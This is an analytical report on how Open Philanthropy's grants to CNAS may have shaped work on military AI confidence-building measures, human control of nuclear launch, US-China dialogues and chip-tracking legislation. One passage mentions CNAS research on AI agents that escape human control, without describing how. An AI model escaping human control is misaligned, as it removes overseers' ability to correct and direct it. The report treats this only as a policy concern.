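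Open Philanthropy did have a small connection with the report. Muehlhauser and Toner, who had both investigated grants to CNAS, reviewed it before publication. Horowitz and Scharre also cite Danzig's *Technology Roulette* for the claim that militaries tend to put safety second when they fear falling behind. But the review doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid for the report, and the citation shows only that Horowitz and Scharre had read Danzig.

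Horowitz said at the March event that the National Security Commission on AI, a body appointed by Congress, had included some of the report's ideas in its final report. He and Scharre had both been consultants to the commission, so its members may have heard the ideas from them directly. If the report did have any influence, the credit belongs to Carnegie's grant before any of Open Philanthropy's.

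### Two proposals for preventing accidental war

Horowitz and Scharre examined confidence-building measures, which usually require less of states than arms control does, and left arms control for later work. They listed many ideas for discussion without endorsing any. The two most concrete are an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems and a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launch.

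The model for the incidents agreement is a 1972 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their ships should behave near each other. An autonomous ship or aircraft adds a problem, because it may do something that no commander intended, and the other side cannot tell whether the action was deliberate. Under the proposal, states would agree on how such systems should behave, share information about where they were deploying them, and perhaps set up a hotline for incidents. A state could also begin alone by announcing that its autonomous systems will fire only if fired upon, and if every state did the same, none of these systems would fire first.

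In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre use submarines to explain the main drawback, which is that states will break the rules if doing so brings a large enough advantage. Agreements can also stay in force but have little effect. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but the incidents continued. Horowitz and Scharre still found some grounds for hope, because a Chinese senior colonel had published an article in 2020 calling for measures of this kind, including on military AI.

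In March 2023 a Russian fighter jet struck and destroyed an American drone over the Black Sea. The jet had dumped fuel and flown in front of the drone. These actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had had a crew, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). The incident is good evidence that the old rules do not cover uncrewed aircraft. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, because a human pilot did the dangerous flying.

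The proposal on nuclear launch would rule out any system that could fire nuclear weapons automatically, so that a malfunction could not start a nuclear war by itself. Horowitz and Scharre concede that such a system has a strategic logic for some states. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want a "dead hand" that retaliates if they die. Without one, leaders might feel more pressure to strike first, or to launch on a false alarm before an attack could kill them. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated version, called Perimeter.

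A rival would find it hard to check whether a state was keeping such a promise. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do the other side little harm, because most states would sign only if they already left the decision to humans. For the same reason, the agreement would be easier to reach but would change little, and the states most likely to want an automatic system would stay out. Its main value would be to reassure rivals and start a conversation with newer nuclear powers. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in 2024, as CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recounts.

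The report's ideas on testing have a more awkward drawback. If states share their methods for testing military AI, a rival may have fewer accidents but also field better weapons. Danzig's advice to help opponents control their technology involves the same tradeoff. Horowitz and Scharre say only that each state would have to judge which danger is greater.

### The working group

In September 2021 Carnegie and Open Philanthropy each gave CNAS an 18-month grant for talks between experts from rival countries. Open Philanthropy funded the working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts. Carnegie funded Track II dialogues (talks between experts who do not represent their governments) among nuclear-armed states. It wanted the group to draft the two agreements proposed in the January report, one on human control of nuclear launch and one on incidents between autonomous systems.

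The two grants very probably supported one project. They started in the same month, ran for the same length of time and concerned the same subject. When Carnegie renewed its grant in 2023, it also described the same four groups of experts. But neither funder mentions the other, and Open Philanthropy's description is less ambitious, since it expected the group only to investigate possible measures.

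Informal talks were worth trying. At the March 2021 event, Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute said the prospects for binding rules from the UN were slim. The pandemic had reduced them further, because some states refused to join a meeting that was partly online. Horowitz and Scharre argue that informal talks, known as Track II, carry little risk because they do not commit any government, although this also limits what they can achieve. Their best hope is that some participants later enter government and use what they learned.

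Neither funder names the participants, so it is impossible to say how close they were to their governments. That closeness greatly affects how valuable the talks were, especially in the case of the Chinese and Russian experts.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about five months into the grants, but this does not seem to have ended Russian involvement. Carnegie's renewal in June 2023 still included Russian experts, and in June 2024 it funded CNAS to continue its dialogues with China and Russia. The grant descriptions are plans, though, and do not show who attended or how often the group met.

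The stated aims became more modest. In 2021 the experts were to draft agreements. In 2023 the aim was to improve their shared understanding of the risks and develop steps that states could take, and in 2024 the plan included a shared glossary. The war may explain the change, or the experts may have found that they used basic terms differently. CNAS does not appear to have published either draft.

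Two later documents look like possible results of the group, but no evidence links them to the 2021 grants. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts wrote after nearly two years of Track II talks. Russians had attended earlier meetings. The paper recommends 22 practices for testing military AI, such as testing under realistic conditions and after deployment, but it is not a draft of either agreement. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) came from a separate dialogue, begun in 2019, with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

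### Later work on autonomous incidents

Other funders paid to develop the incidents agreement further. CNAS held a workshop in 2023 with $100,000 from a fund run by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, which describes the workshop in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. A fund run by the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000. Together, the two funds gave almost twice as much as Open Philanthropy had given the working group.

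The workshop brought together officials, military officers, diplomats and staff from AI companies to criticise a draft paper. The draft was much more detailed than the 2021 report. For example, it discussed how the 2014 agreement between the United States and China defines military vessels in a way that seems to leave out uncrewed ones. It also dealt with remotely piloted and autonomous systems together, because they differ only in software, which a rival cannot see. Groups of participants then played out a South China Sea crisis, set in 2030, under different sets of rules.

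One participant thought that people had spent more hours on these measures that day than in all the years before. This is hard to believe after two years of Carnegie-funded workshops, but there had certainly been little earlier work on the details. Some participants had recently taken part in a Track II dialogue between the United States and China and advised the others on what the Chinese might accept. Founders Pledge does not identify the dialogue, so it is unclear whether it was the one Open Philanthropy helped fund.

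CNAS (2024) published what appears to be the finished version of the paper the following March. This version recommends extending existing US-China agreements to uncrewed systems, setting standard signals for these systems, and giving them a way to show that their operators have lost control. It also proposes zones that armed uncrewed systems may not enter and a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems. If China will not agree, the United States could adopt the principles alone.

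## Did the early grants lead to a larger programme and to changes in policy?

Open Philanthropy's giving to CNAS grew quickly after the early grants. In July 2022, ten months after the last of them, it committed $4,816,710 over three years to work on AI policy and governance. It raised this to $5,149,398 in April 2024, and Good Ventures records another grant of $8,324,325 over three years in June 2025. The two follow-on grants come to $13.5 million, about 15 times the total of the five early grants. It is much harder to show that the money changed government policy.

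### The follow-on grants and their project

The first follow-on grant averaged $1.7 million a year. The second, which is current, averages $2.8 million a year, about a fifth of CNAS's 2024 revenue of $14.1 million, as reported by InfluenceWatch. Unlike the early grants, it is large enough that losing it would certainly leave a significant gap in CNAS's budget.

The closest thing to a documented link between the small grants and the large ones is the planning grant that Open Philanthropy made in October 2020. Open Philanthropy funded a whole programme on AI governance 21 months later. Its entry for the larger grant doesn't mention the planning work, but the sequence still looks like a funder trying out a grantee with a small grant before committing more money. Open Philanthropy might have funded such a programme anyway, since Scharre was already well known and Carnegie had been paying for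 closely related work at CNAS for years.

In August 2022, CNAS announced the programme as a multi-year project on AI Safety and Stability and credited Open Philanthropy with supporting it (CNAS, 2022). CNAS has since renamed it AI Security and Stability. The table shows the main lines of work CNAS listed at the launch, in a June 2025 report, and on the project's 2026 page, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*.

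| Line of work | August 2022 | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic AI failures | Yes | Yes | Within a wider line on risks from advanced AI |
| Safe and reliable AI in the US military | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power as a way to govern AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly to preserve US advantage |
| Chinese decisions on AI and stability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russian decisions on AI and stability | No | Yes | No |
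| US economic tools for shaping AI abroad | No | No | Yes |

At the launch, CNAS stressed that one country's military AI affects the safety of others, and it wanted measures that would improve stability among all nations. The 2026 description focuses much more on competition with China. That fits poorly with the first early grant, which paid Danzig to argue that technological superiority is not the same as security. But the 2026 list also covers AI agents that escape human control and the dangers of US-China competition itself, so CNAS has not abandoned its original concern. Some of the change may be presentational, since an administration that wants to win an AI race is more likely to listen to advice about security than about safety.

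### What the project has published

The project page lists 34 items under further reading, including a Netflix documentary and the 2021 report that Carnegie paid for, so the list does not show who funded each item.

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026) credits Coefficient Giving. Daniel Remler, who previously led AI policy in a State Department office, argues that Washington pays too much attention to how far Chinese AI trails American AI, because a Chinese system that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American one is better. Remler assesses systems from seven Chinese developers and finds that some can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. When the report came out, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months late. Remler wants one within 72 hours of each release.

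*Red Lines* also offers some evidence on whether donors shape what CNAS writes. Remler complains that Western researchers have concentrated on American developers and inflated the risks of their technology. Coefficient Giving has spent heavily on that kind of research, so it's hard to see this passage as an attempt to please the funder.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, is on the same project page but credits Founders Pledge instead. It recommends more money and authority for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests advanced models, as well as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and rehearsals for AI emergencies. If Congress adopts any of these recommendations, the credit will belong first to Founders Pledge's grant.

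The second follow-on grant shows that Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough with CNAS to pay more, but not that the first one affected policy. A funder can renew a grant because it likes the research, trusts the staff or has more money to spend. The public explanation for the $8.3 million is about as short as the one for Scharre's $116,744. In its entry, Good Ventures notes that the 2025 grant follows the one from 2022, but gives no reasons for the renewal, results from the first three years or test of success for the next three.

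### Human control of nuclear launch

The first possible case of influence concerns human control of nuclear launch. Horowitz and Scharre discussed a commitment to it in the January 2021 report, and several governments have since moved in that direction. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper on responsible practices to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites both documents as evidence that all four countries have ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions.

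The two authors could reach officials through their consulting for the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended in March 2021 that the United States publicly affirm human control of nuclear weapons and seek the same promise from Russia and China. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022 to run an office on emerging capabilities. The post put him in a good position to promote the idea from inside, but it does not show that he contributed to the July paper.

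Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report at most helped to turn an established practice into a public promise, because American officials already supported human control of nuclear weapons. The commission described it as existing US policy. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI, said nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use it. Horowitz notes that even in the Cold War, a human had to activate the American system for sending launch orders. He and Scharre had also published a paper on AI and nuclear stability with Alexander Velez-Green in 2019, before Open Philanthropy funded any of Scharre's work.

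An outside group had more room to make a difference in China. Open Philanthropy's working group included Chinese experts, who might have promoted the idea there. But its grant ran out around March 2023, about 20 months before Biden and Xi reached their agreement, and Carnegie kept such talks going. CNAS continued to argue for the idea in public. A year after the American, British and French paper, CNAS's *Sharper* (2023) featured an article by Noah Greene that called on the nuclear powers to reach an agreement.

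Horowitz's own theory suggests another explanation. He argues that a state is less likely to take risks with nuclear AI if it is confident that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Such a state gains little from a faster or more automatic response, so it gives up little by promising human control. Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, is not among the four countries on his list. If he is right, persuasion by think tanks would explain little.

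The autumn 2026 talks went further than the 2024 agreement in some respects. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders met again in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

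The incident channel looks a little like the hotline in the 2021 report, but it falls far short of that report's agreement on autonomous incidents, which Horowitz was still presenting as a proposal in spring 2026. Governments had decades of experience with crisis hotlines and did not need CNAS to suggest one. Much of the pressure on Trump concerned a different subject. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing the president over his dealings with Xi while the dispute about selling AI technology to China continued.

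### Tracking AI chips

CNAS has a better case for influence on chips, because it published detailed proposals well before Congress acted. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers propose using the chips themselves to enforce export rules. Each advanced chip would contain a protected "security module" that checks whether the chip is running approved, up-to-date software. The module could also require a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would disable the chip, so a smuggled chip could become useless when its licence expired.

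Similar hardware could let a company prove how much computation it had used to train a model without revealing its data. This would help with verification, which Scharre and Lamberth had found difficult. Aarne, Fist and Withers say many chips already have parts of this technology, but ordinary versions can't resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. They estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build versions that can.

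CNAS wrote the report with another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report's web summary does not name a funder. The grant probably supported the report, because it falls within the project's work on computing power, but this is less certain than for *Red Lines*. CNAS (2024) followed the report that December with a paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri on securing the chip supply chain by similar means.

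Five months later, on 15 May 2025, eight members of the House introduced the bill as the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says that Scott's was the last approval needed. The bill is likely to become law soon, but had not by 5 December.

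Grunewald and Fist (2025) credit Open Philanthropy in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, but the CNAS paper came out in June 2025, the month after the bill was introduced and too late to inspire it. They recommend that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. They also want Congress to reward whistleblowers, but they note that senators had already introduced a bill to do so in April.

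The paper could still have helped the bill advance by quantifying the problem. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They built a probabilistic model from press reports of known cases and compared it with other evidence, including 132 listings of restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. They warn that the result is a range of possible outcomes, not a count of confirmed cases.

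The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, uses the same figure in its endorsement of the Chip Security Act, writing that "an estimated 140,000 advanced chips" reached China in 2024. CNAS is probably the source. The endorsement omits the very wide range around the number, which makes the estimate sound much firmer than it was meant to. This is the clearest sign that work funded by the follow-on grants entered the debate on the bill, though it was used by an advocacy group, not a legislator.

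Other causes can account for the bill itself. The Commerce Department had asked for comments on similar mechanisms in October 2023, before *Secure, Governable Chips* was published, as the report acknowledges. According to a press release summarised by Asianet Newsable, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says the bill responds to concerns in its own report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which it found had used advanced Nvidia chips. Criminal cases added to the pressure. In *Moolenaar* (2025), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited a new smuggling indictment in calling for the bill's passage.

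The bill also leaves out the most distinctive part of the 2024 proposal by Aarne, Fist and Withers, a licence that could shut a chip down. It would require verification of a chip's location, and the Action Fund praises it for doing without "kill switches" or changes to hardware. It might not even require a technical mechanism, because periodic audits at the buyer's site would count under the version that the House committee passed, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

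CNAS may have mattered most on the question of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). More than a year before the bill existed, CNAS had published a technical argument that tracking was feasible. Showing that this argument influenced the bill's sponsors would require a citation in a hearing or committee report, or an account from one of them.

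A match between a bill and a CNAS paper is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because CNAS publishes so much advice. Another measure headed for the defence bill would restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Janet Egan, one of the project's experts, and Lennart Heim had argued that America should rent chips to China instead of selling them. Congress is therefore moving towards one CNAS recommendation and away from another. CNAS would also have to share any credit for the chip work, since Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Fist also holds a senior post at the Institute for Progress, another think tank.

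### Losing access to the Pentagon

CNAS's links with the armed forces weakened in 2026, when the Defense Department limited its ties with several universities and think tanks. InfluenceWatch, citing the New York Times of 28 February, reports that a department memo bars service members from certain graduate programmes and fellowships at these institutions from September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the aim was to give military leaders a "more rigorous and relevant education".

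The decision concerns education, so Pentagon officials can still read CNAS reports and meet their authors. But it threatens a slower kind of influence, in which an officer spends a year at a think tank and takes its ideas back to the service. This threat matters most for the project's work on safe military AI, which needs the Pentagon's cooperation. The chip proposals depend mainly on Congress and the Commerce Department, which the memo does not bind.
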